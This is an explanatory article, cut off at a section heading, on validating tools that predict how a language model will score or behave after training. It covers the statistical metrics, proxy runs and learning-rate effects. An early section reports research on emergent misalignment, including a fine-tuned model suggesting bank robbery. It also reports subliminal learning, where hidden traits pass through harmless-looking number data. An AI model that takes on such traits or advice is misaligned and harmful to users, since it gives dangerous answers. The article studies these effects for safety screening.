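# Validating tools that predict training outcomes

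## What these tools predict and how agreement is measured

A training-outcome predictor estimates how a language model will score or behave after training on a dataset, before the developer carries out that training in full. Some predictors forecast a benchmark score, while others rank candidate datasets or describe habits the model is likely to pick up. Developers want them because training is expensive and finished models sometimes behave in ways nobody intended. The evidence for a predictor is usually a single correlation between its predictions and the actual results across a set of completed training runs. How far that correlation justifies skipping a training run depends on what it measures and what the developer wants the prediction for.

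### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This gives the model general knowledge and skills but does not teach it to respond like an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, often made up of prompts paired with good answers.

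Preference training works from comparisons instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed its best-known method, DPO, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. An update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

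In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported the cost of these stages for a fully open model with 32 billion parameters. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 of those days. The later stages took about nine, partly because the team ran each of them several times with different settings. A predictor could therefore save money either on a huge run that a developer can afford only once or on small runs that a developer repeats many times.

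### Why outcomes surprise developers

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on narrowly bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and got malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice, which makes it harder to screen out harmful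 datasets by reading them.

The shift can be large. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers in more than 95% of test completions before fine-tuning, and misaligned answers in more than 40% after training on wrong advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the shift as broad but uneven across test questions. To look for a pattern, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. Training a model on bad medical tutoring should therefore harm its finance tutoring more than its medical summaries.

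Subliminal learning is stranger because the training data look harmless. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love, say, cats. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, discard any output that contains something other than numbers, and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on what remains. The student then tends to say cats when asked for its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and added politicians to the list of preferences. In the most striking case, a control student answered "Donald Trump" about 0.06% of the time, while a student whose teacher had the Trump preference did so about 78% of the time. A simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53,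 where guessing would score 0.50.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks, so it is not limited to number sequences. But van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, and in another the students trained on elephant, dog and tiger data became less likely to name those animals. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues traced much of the variation to the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by a number called the rank. A preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The system prompt used in the test also mattered. One student named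 wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor for such effects and describes them as largely independent of model architecture and optimisation. These later experiments suggest otherwise, since the same dataset can leave a strong trait or none, depending on which model the developer trains and how.

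### The formal set-up

*M* is the base model, *D* is the dataset and *A* is the training method, including settings such as the learning rate. Training *M* on *D* with *A* produces a new model, and *R* is the result of testing that model, such as a benchmark score or the percentage of answers that show some behaviour. Before the run, the predictor produces *P*, an estimate of *R*. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation for a tool that forecasts benchmark scores after fine-tuning, and treats the settings as part of the input.

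Some tools don't take training settings as input. The estimator in *From Data to Behavior*, for example, is defined as a function of only the dataset and the model. If LoRA rank can determine whether a trait appears, such a tool will make the same prediction for runs that differ only in rank, even when their outcomes differ.

*R* can also vary between runs with the same *M*, *D* and *A*, because the random starting values and the order of the data can differ. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) therefore treats *R* as a random variable. If predictions are scored by squared error, the best possible *P* is the average *R* given the information available to the predictor, and even that leaves some error. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on 25 text corpora with three seeds each, and for some corpora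 the standard deviation between seeds reached two percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. Both *DataDecide* and *TuneAhead* therefore average *R* over three seeds before scoring any prediction, whereas a developer who trains once gets the result of a single seed.

Predictions made "before the run" also differ in how much training they require. *TuneAhead* needs a 100-step trial run on each candidate dataset. *DataDecide* relies on proxy runs, which are complete training runs of much smaller models. The method in *From Data to Behavior* requires no training. It averages the model's internal activity over the training examples, adds that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and records how the answers change. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this took 449 seconds of chip time, compared with 2,519 seconds for the fine-tuning run it was meant to predict.

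### What counts as one data point

Every correlation is over a set of things, and studies in this area correlate over quite different things.

- A dataset. Magnusson and colleagues compare 25 pretraining corpora. These make 300 possible pairs, but only 25 separate corpora stand behind the 300 comparisons.
- A run. In *TuneAhead* the unit is one dataset with one choice of settings, and there are more than 1,300 of them. Many of the datasets are variants of the same public sources, which the researchers cut down, sliced by topic or corrupted with wrong labels.
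- A behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predict which features of a model's responses will become more or less common after DPO. Their headline R² of 0.9 is over clusters of such features, all from a single preference dataset and a single comparison of the model before and after training.
- A test question. Zhang and colleagues predict how a fine-tuned model's alignment score will vary from one question to the next.
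- A training example. Data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a model's output, and researchers usually check it with the linear datamodeling score, which involves retraining on random subsets of the data.

A high correlation over one of these units gives little reason to expect a high correlation over another. Suppose a tool predicts how many percentage points three behaviours will rise after training: bulleted lists, long answers and flattery. For each of three datasets, it correctly predicts 30 for lists and 20 for length. For flattery, it predicts 3, 2 and 1, but the true figures are 1, 2 and 3. Within any one dataset, the correlation across behaviours is above 0.99, because lists change a lot and flattery changes little. But a developer who used the tool to find the dataset that teaches the least flattery would pick the third, which teaches the most.

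### The basic statistics

This numerical example illustrates the definitions using five datasets, the score a model reaches after training on each, and the forecasts of two hypothetical predictors, X and Y.

| Dataset | Actual score (R) | Forecast by X | Forecast by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 61 | 50 |
| 3 | 54 | 62 | 54 |
| 4 | 56 | 63 | 58 |
| 5 | 58 | 64 | 56 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points (P, R) follow some straight line that slopes upward or downward:

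$$r = \frac{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)^2 \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

A bar over a variable marks its average. X gets a perfect 1 and Y gets 0.8, although every forecast by X is at least six points too high. The score is 1 whenever the forecasts and outcomes fall on an upward-sloping straight line, even if the forecasts are wrong.

Spearman's rho (ρ) keeps only the order. Replace each value by its rank, let d be the difference between the predicted and the actual rank, and, if there are no ties,

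$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here n is the number of data points. Y swaps two neighbouring pairs, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. X again gets 1. If dataset 5 had scored 90 instead of 58, ρ for X would still be 1, but r would fall to 0.80.

R² compares the squared errors with those of a lazy forecaster who knows the average outcome and predicts it every time:

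$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (R_i - P_i)^2}{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}$$

Y gets 1 − 16/40 = 0.6. X gets 1 − 330/40 = −7.25, far worse than the lazy forecaster. Some papers use the same symbol for the square of Pearson's r, which would give X a perfect score, so it helps to check which formula a paper uses.

Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the typical size of a miss in the units of the score itself:

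$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (P_i - R_i)^2}$$

The error is 8.1 points for X and 1.8 for Y. Among real tools, too, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a small error. Luo and colleagues tested the full TuneAhead predictor and a reduced version that uses only the dataset, without a trial run. Both have r = 0.99 to two decimal places, but the full version's predictions are within three points of the true score 95.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the reduced version.

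The calibration slope and intercept come from fitting a line that gives actual outcomes in terms of predicted ones, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) does for medical forecasts:

$$R_i = a + b\,P_i + \text{error}$$

Ideally, the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0. The fit gives b = 0.8 and a = 10.8 for Y, and b = 2 and a = −70 for X. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) explains that a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. A slope above 1 means they are too bunched together. The intercept is easiest to interpret when the slope is fixed at 1, because it then equals the average of R − P. That average is −8 for X, which overestimates, and 0 for Y.

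The slope depends on the direction of the fit. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) fits the line in the opposite direction, predicted on actual, which gives X a slope of 0.5 instead of 2. A straight-line fit can also hide curvature. *X-CAL* (2021), which covers forecasts of survival times, constructs calibration curves that have slope 1 and intercept 0 but that no well-calibrated model could produce.

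Coverage applies when a predictor gives a range, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U, instead of a single figure. It is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left(L_i \le R_i \le U_i\right)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If Y's forecasts each had a range of plus or minus one point and a stated coverage of 80%, only dataset 3 would fall inside its range, so the actual coverage would be 20%. Widening the range to plus or minus three points would include all five, but a range six points wide is not much help when the best and worst datasets are eight points apart.

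### Three uses and three views

A developer may want a prediction in order to choose among options, such as pretraining corpora or versions of a fine-tuning set. This is the stated purpose of *DataDecide*. The developer will train on one of the options regardless, so the loss from a wrong choice is the difference in score between that option and the best one. Predictor X works well here because it leads the developer to choose dataset 5, the best option. Predictor Y leads to dataset 4, which scores two points lower.

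Deciding whether a run is worth its cost is different, because the alternative is not to train at all. Luo and colleagues describe a go/no-go rule in which the developer sets a threshold and launches the run only if P reaches it. With a threshold of 55, a developer using X would launch all five runs, three of which fall short of 55. A developer using Y would launch only the runs on datasets 4 and 5, the two that reach it.

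The remaining use is to clear a dataset as safe. *From Data to Behavior* comes closest to this aim because it tries to predict biased and unsafe behaviour before fine-tuning, in data that neither human readers nor strong models could flag. The table of scores doesn't help with this, since a model could score 58 on a benchmark and still recommend bank robbery. Luo and colleagues also warn that their tool should not be viewed as a safety filter. A false alarm wastes a usable dataset, but a missed alarm is worse because it lets a harmful model through, perhaps with no further check if the prediction has replaced the test.

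The studies state three main aims for a predictor. The first is to rank the options correctly, so that the developer picks well even if every forecast is off. Researchers measure this by how often the tool picks the better of two options (decision accuracy) or by how much worse its choice performs than the best option (regret). The second is to predict the score itself, because a developer can't rely on a score threshold if the forecasts are eight points too high. The third is to predict the particular behaviours that a dataset will teach, including ones nobody thought to measure. Bhalla and colleagues state this aim most plainly when they ask whether one can inspect a preference dataset before training and decide which behaviours the model may learn. A single study can have several of these aims, and *TuneAhead* lists ranking, go/no-go decisions and diagnosis among its goals.

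## The view that correct ranking is enough

If a team will train on one of its candidate corpora regardless, a prediction matters only if it affects which corpus the team chooses. Predictor X's forecasts were all too high, but they were as useful to the developer as exact forecasts would have been because they led to the same choice.

Ranking also suits the way developers make these predictions. They usually rely on proxy runs with small models, which nearly always score lower than large ones, so a small model's score is a poor forecast of a large model's. But if corpus A beats corpus B on small models, it may well do so on large ones too. RegMix, a method for setting the proportions of different data sources, depends on this. It trains many tiny models on different mixtures, fits a regression to their results and selects the mixture with the best predicted result. The survey *Data Mixing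 for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) identifies RegMix's core assumption as rank invariance, meaning that the order of the mixtures stays largely the same from small models to large ones.

### Decision accuracy and regret

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of options that the predictor puts in the right order:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,b)} \mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(P_a - P_b) = \operatorname{sign}(R_a - R_b)\right]$$

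Decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of options that a tool ranks correctly, and guessing gets about 50%. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Signal and Noise* that this is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, on a different scale. If there are no ties, tau is twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

Regret measures what the errors cost. A developer can often afford to train on more than one option, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, define it for a shortlist of the predictor's top k choices. They use loss, where lower is better. For scores, where higher is better, the definition becomes

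$$\text{regret}_k = \max_{i} R_i - \max_{i \in S_k} R_i$$

where S_k is the set of k options with the highest predictions. The table below shows how three hypothetical predictors rank the same five datasets.

| Dataset | Actual score | Rank by V | Rank by W | Rank by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 62 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 61 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

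V swaps the best two datasets and W swaps the worst two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.9 and a decision accuracy of 90%. But a developer who trains on the dataset V ranks first gets 64 instead of 70, a regret of six points. Training on V's top two datasets and keeping the better model would reduce that regret to zero. W ranks the best dataset first, so following it leads to no regret. Z also ranks the best dataset first but puts the other four in reverse order. Its rank correlation is 0 and its decision accuracy is 40%, worse than guessing, yet its regret is zero.

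Regret is therefore closer to what the developer cares about. But one set of candidates gives only one value of regret for each k, and a predictor can reach zero by luck, as Z may have done. Decision accuracy is less affected by luck because it uses every pair of candidates, so a convincing study should report both measures.

### Checking the order against full runs

Developers used to support a ranking method by training one large model on the data it selected and showing that the model scored well. Magnusson and colleagues point out that the other datasets might have done better. *DataDecide* includes training runs on 25 corpora, so the alternatives can be compared. The corpora include well-known web collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and variants that differ in filtering, deduplication or the mix of sources. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion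 parameters, on each corpus with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The ranking to be predicted is the order of the corpora by the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

The simplest method is to train one small model on each corpus and assume that the order will hold at full scale. With 150-million-parameter models, this method ranks about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. Training compute is approximately proportional to parameters times tokens, so each proxy run uses about 2% as much compute as the corresponding full run.

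Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a method that fits a scaling law (a curve that relates compute to performance) to several model sizes for each corpus and extrapolates to the target. None led to better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute. This is good evidence for the ranking view, because these methods forecast the score itself and the forecasts didn't improve the choice. In principle, they can anticipate a crossover, where a corpus that trails on small models overtakes on large ones, which ranking at one size can't do. The researchers frequently saw the curves cross but had trouble telling real crossovers from evaluation noise.

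This kind of check takes a lot of compute. Pretraining for *DataDecide* took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, roughly 60% of the chip time used for the entire 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. This helps explain why the largest target in the suite has only 1 billion parameters, and why nobody has published a similar test at the scale where a wrong choice costs millions.

### Finer measures for small models

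The 80% figure is for the average of ten benchmarks, and decision accuracy varies a lot between individual benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxy runs with 100,000 times less compute than the target rank the corpora consistently. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, decision accuracy rises above a trivial level only when the predictions come from partly trained versions of the target models.

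Accuracy is a crude measure for a weak model because it counts an answer as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% after training on corpus A and 30% after training on corpus B, and gives some wrong option 40% in both cases. The model gets the question wrong both times, so its accuracy is the same even though B taught it more. The difference shows up in the average probability of the correct answer.

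Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking small models by this probability gave better decisions than ranking them by accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks. On two coding benchmarks, it raised decision accuracy from a trivial level to about 80%, even though the target was still the ordinary accuracy of the large models. With such measures, several benchmarks were more than 80% predictable at 0.01% of the target compute.

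The explanation is partly statistical. To order two corpora correctly, a benchmark must separate them by more than the random variation between runs. The probability measure helps on many tasks because it either reduces this variation or spreads the corpora further apart. Heineman and colleagues expressed this idea as a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models divided by the average score, and the noise is the relative standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (saved copies from late in training). Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. A developer can calculate the ratio from small models alone and find out which benchmarks are useful for ranking before paying for a large run.

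Mathematics is a harder case. On two common maths benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed close to trivial whichever measure the researchers used on the small models. It rose above 80% only when they also changed the target from the large model's accuracy to the probability it gives to the correct answer. That is easier to predict, but a developer usually wants a model that solves the problems. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) similarly warns that tiny proxy runs tend to be inaccurate when the goal includes maths and code, because the models have had too little training. The probability measure also tends to lose its advantage over accuracy once the small models' compute is within a factor of ten of the target's.

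Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report the best published result on the same 25 corpora in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a small model a worked solution written by a stronger model and measure how well the small model predicts each token. A model may predict much of a solution even if it can't solve the problem itself. Their best measure is the share of the solution's tokens that are among the small model's five most likely predictions, with more weight on common tokens. Using proxy models with 4 million parameters and about 1/100,000 of the target compute, they ranked more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly with this measure. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed over a tenth of the target compute to do as well.

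That result is probably somewhat too favorable, because Patel and colleagues chose among 80 candidate measures after seeing the results. Another of their experiments, which ranks 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks, gives an idea of how much this matters. The best single measure had an average rank correlation of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it using some benchmarks and tested it on others. They also haven't shown that the method can select pretraining data for hard reasoning tasks, because the benchmarks in the 25-corpus test don't require much reasoning.

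### How the learning rate changes the order

*DataDecide* sets the learning rate and other training settings by model size and uses the same ones for every corpus. Wang and colleagues argue that this approach, though it looks fair, makes the wrong comparison. In a company, one team selects the data and another then tunes the settings to suit it. The best dataset is the one that gives the best model after tuning, and different datasets need different settings.

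A small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. One experiment compared two versions of DCLM, a large web corpus: the original and one with stricter removal of repeated text. It trained a 125-million-parameter model on each version at two similar learning rates, both of which a practitioner might reasonably choose. On both validation loss and benchmarks, the original version did better at the lower rate and the stricter version did better at the higher rate.

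The main experiment covered 23 datasets: ten mixtures from the Pile (a collection of text from many sources), three established web corpora, six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality text and four versions of DCLM. The proxy models had 70 to 125 million parameters and the targets had up to 1 billion. For each dataset, the researchers searched over combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay to find the target model's best result. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

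With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxy models' loss and the tuned targets' loss was below 0.75. With much smaller rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of proxy model. If predictions and outcomes roughly follow a joint bell curve, these correlations mean that about 78% and 88% of pairs are in the right order, so the smaller rates remove nearly half of the ordering errors. The recommended rates are between 0.000001 and 0.00001, 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. A model trained this way learns too slowly to be useful itself, but the order of the datasets emerges early. In one test, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95 after little more than a quarter of the normal training steps.

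Regret improved as well. With standard learning rates and a small shortlist, choosing by proxy could raise validation loss by more than 0.25. For comparison, when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the six quality mixtures, the best and worst tuned losses differed by a little over 0.2. In that comparison, a learning rate of 0.003 made a 70:30 mixture of higher- and lower-quality text look best, although its tuned loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50:50 mixture's.

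Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss and η the learning rate. The validation loss then changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

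The first term is larger when the training data push the model in the same direction as the validation data would. The second term reflects curvature, which can make a step overshoot. It grows with the square of η, so it matters little at small learning rates but can outweigh the first term at large ones.

Suppose the dot product in the first term is 10 for dataset A and 9 for dataset B, and the curvature factor in the second term is 100 for A and 20 for B. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.095 on A and 0.089 on B, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, it falls by 0.5 on A and 0.8 on B. The order reverses at η = 0.025.

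This is only an intuition, because a real run has thousands of steps, but some direct evidence supports it. The researchers summed the first term over the first 2,000 steps of the proxy runs and compared the totals with the tuned targets' losses. The rank correlation was about 0.88 and stayed high at larger learning rates, where the correlation for the proxies' actual losses fell below 0.4. They also proved that small learning rates preserve the order of datasets in sufficiently wide random-feature models, which are a simplified kind of neural network that mathematicians can analyse.

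All of these runs go through the data only once. A full-scale run may repeat a small, valuable source several times, while a short proxy run on the same mixture uses each document at most once. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that this difference is why mixture experiments fail to scale. A smaller learning rate wouldn't obviously fix the problem.

### How large a gap the order survives

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied how small a proxy model can be before its results stop agreeing with a larger model's. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection algorithms. Their 57-million-parameter proxy was about 13 times smaller than the 760-million-parameter reference model. Under the usual rule of scaling training data in proportion to model size, it also trains on about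 13 times fewer tokens, so it uses about 175 times less compute. The proxy's loss generally correlated strongly with the reference model's across the ten datasets.

Agreement was weaker on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less compute than the reference model, had the weakest agreement of any proxy on these two sets but agreed well on the other four. A developer who checked only the average, or only the other four sets, would have missed the problem. Low accuracy did not reliably indicate weak agreement. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, some proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still correlated highly with the reference model's.

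These ten datasets are probably easier to rank than the ones developers compare in practice. Wikipedia and a general web crawl differ far more than two filtered versions of the same crawl, which is the kind of choice a developer usually faces late in a project. Proxy models did less well on the finer task of selecting individual training examples for the reference model. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used four times less compute, although the selected data still beat a random sample at every proxy size.

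There is little evidence for larger models. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a data mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 16-billion-parameter model, beating a hand-tuned mixture. This is encouraging, but the two models are close in size. It is also the kind of evidence that Magnusson and colleagues criticised, since it compares the chosen mixture with only one alternative and does not show whether a third would have been better.

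### Choosing between models of the same size

A ranking that is correct on one measure can still be wrong on the measure that matters to developers. Most of the correlations that Wang and colleagues report are for loss on text from the Pile. But developers fine-tune their pretrained models, and a lower loss before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a better model afterwards.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, using 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model. The variants differed in their training objective, learning rate, mix of data sources or filtering. They fine-tuned each variant for commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they then checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning could identify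 the one that did better afterwards.

Perplexity, the standard measurement, is a transformation of the loss, and lower values mean that the model predicts text better. Choosing the variant with the lower perplexity did worse than the 50% expected from chance. It was right for 33% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, 38% with retrieved documents and 35% from memory.

The published scores also show the regret from choosing by perplexity. Three of the 50 variants tied for the best perplexity, and after fine-tuning they scored between 69.8 and 70.4 on commonsense reasoning. Scores across all 50 ranged from 68.7 to 75.4, so choosing by perplexity loses about five points compared with the best variant, which had the worst perplexity of all.

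Perplexity ranked variants poorly on commonsense reasoning even when only their training data differed. Six variants trained on next-token prediction with the same learning rate but different mixes of sources, which is the choice a data team faces. Perplexity gave the right order for 5 of their 15 pairs, though that is a small sample. Comparisons across all the variants may be unfair to perplexity, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token and some variants, including the variant discussed above, trained on a different objective, such as filling in missing spans of text. Learning rates also complicate those comparisons. Among the five variants that used prefix language modelling (predicting the rest of a text from its beginning) and the full data mix, each increase in the learning rate raised the commonsense score, from 70.0 to 73.6 in all, while perplexity generally got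 worse.

Other measurements did better. The best single one, the pretrained model's score on questions that came with retrieved documents and five worked examples, ranked 70% to 77% of pairs correctly, depending on the task. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five measurements, using 30 of the variants at a time and testing on the other 20. It ranked 73% to 75% of pairs correctly. A developer would have had to fine-tune the classifier's top seven or eight choices to be sure of including the best model.

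The classifier's error rate was 25%, but most of the errors were on pairs where the choice hardly mattered. It was near chance on the fifth of pairs with the closest results and right about 90% of the time on the fifth with the widest gaps. Some mistakes on near-ties are unavoidable, since another seed might reverse the result. A measurement can make such errors and still rank a good variant near the top. The single best measurement ordered only 70% of pairs correctly on commonsense reasoning, and its first choice was 1.9 points short of the best variant, but one of its top four was within 0.02 points of the best.

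Probably the best argument for the ranking view is that a predictor with modest decision accuracy can still be useful if its mistakes are mostly on close pairs and the developer can test a shortlist of candidates. Perplexity doesn't meet the first condition, because its accuracy got worse as the gap between the models widened.

### What a ranking leaves out

If every score in the table of five datasets were 40 points lower, the order would be the same, and so would all three predictors' rank correlation, decision accuracy and regret. Dataset 1 would still come first, with a score of 30. These statistics depend only on comparisons between the options, so they cannot show whether the five options are all good or all bad.

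Correct ranking may be enough for a team that has to train on something. A team that could also decide not to train needs a forecast it can compare with a threshold. This need is greatest when the behaviour being predicted is harmful. Suppose a developer has several fine-tuning sets that all contain bad medical advice, and a predictor correctly identifies the one that causes the least misalignment. The predictor's regret is zero, but the resulting model may still give dangerous answers. Ranking also doesn't help when there is only one candidate dataset, as is common when a customer supplies the fine-tuning data.

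## The view that the predicted score itself must be right

If a team goes ahead with a training run only when the predicted score meets a threshold, the size of the prediction error can change the decision. Suppose the threshold is 55 and the model would score 58. A prediction of 50 would lead the team to cancel a run that would have succeeded, even if the tool ranks datasets perfectly.

The forecast doesn't have to be exact, as long as its errors are small compared with the distance to the threshold and the developer knows how large they are. A forecast of 30 for a run that would score 38 is 8 points too low, but the developer would rightly skip the run at either score.

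A defender of ranking could point out that a wrong scale is easy to fix. For example, doubling predictor X's forecasts and subtracting 70 gives the exact scores. But the developer needs completed runs of the same kind to find the correction, and no such correction removes random scatter.

### How TuneAhead makes a forecast

Luo and colleagues designed TuneAhead for this kind of decision and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They built it in four steps.

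1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, more than 1,300 times with LoRA. The datasets had between 500 and 25,000 examples, and up to 20% of the labels were wrong. The outcome R is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
2. They described each dataset with 14 numbers. These include its size, the share of near-duplicates, the variety of its vocabulary, the share of examples that are unlike the rest, and the untrained model's perplexity on the text.
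3. They ran a 100-step probe (a short trial of the planned training) and took ten more numbers from it. Some describe the loss: where it starts, how fast it falls and how much it jumps around. Others describe the gradients, such as whether successive updates point in similar directions. Another number is how much the loss rises after a small random change to the weights.
4. They trained a predictor to estimate R from the 24 numbers.

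The predictor uses gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree here uses cut-offs on the 24 numbers to sort the runs into at most four groups, and adds a small correction to the forecast for each group. To make a forecast for a new dataset, the developer computes the descriptors, runs the probe and adds up the corrections from all the trees.

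The probe uses about 4.3% as much compute as a full run, and the descriptors use about 0.2%. Lengthening the probe from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within two points of the true score only from 82.5% to 82.8%.

Luo and colleagues also split each forecast into contributions from the 24 numbers, to explain why a run is likely to fail. For one dataset the tool forecast a score of 21.2, mostly because of an unstable loss, many near-duplicates and many outliers. The real score was 20.2. They then lowered the learning rate, changed other optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers, which raised the score to 48.7. Because they made all these changes together, the result doesn't show which part of the diagnosis was right. The repaired run would still have counted as a failure in their main analysis, which used a threshold of 55 points.

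### What a correlation of 0.99 hides

Luo and colleagues compared the full tool with two reduced versions and four simpler methods on held-out runs from the same collection. Among the simpler methods, early-stop extrapolation extends the probe's validation loss in a straight line, and ProxyLM predicts the score from the scores of much smaller models.

| Method | r | R² | RMSE (points) | Within 1 point | Within 3 points |
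|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stop extrapolation | 0.90 | 0.81 | 7.43 | 11.2% | 32.8% |
| Untrained model's perplexity | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6.58 | 8.6% | 32.8% |
| TuneAhead, descriptors only | 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.50 | 14.9% | 49.3% |
| TuneAhead, probe only | 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.38 | 19.8% | 55.6% |
| Slope of the probe's loss | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.33 | 29.9% | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.11 | 40.7% | 85.8% |
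| TuneAhead, full | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.47 | 50.0% | 95.1% |

Four of these methods have a correlation of 0.99, even though their typical errors range from 1.47 to 3.50 points. The less accurate tool can even have the higher correlation. The slope of the probe's loss has a slightly lower correlation than the descriptors-only version of TuneAhead, but its predictions fall within one point of the actual score twice as often.

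Some of the descriptors-only version's error is probably a bias that a straight-line correction would remove. If the actual scores have a standard deviation of s, the best such correction leaves an error of

$$s\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

With s at about 17.5 points (worked out below) and r between 0.985 and 0.995, the remaining error would be between 1.7 and 3.0 points. That is better than 3.5 but worse than the full tool's 1.47.

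A tool can also have the same correlation on two benchmarks but make larger errors on one of them. Luo and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The full tool's forecasts again had a correlation of r = 0.99 with the actual scores, but only 74.8% of them were within three points.

### Why R² depends on the spread of outcomes

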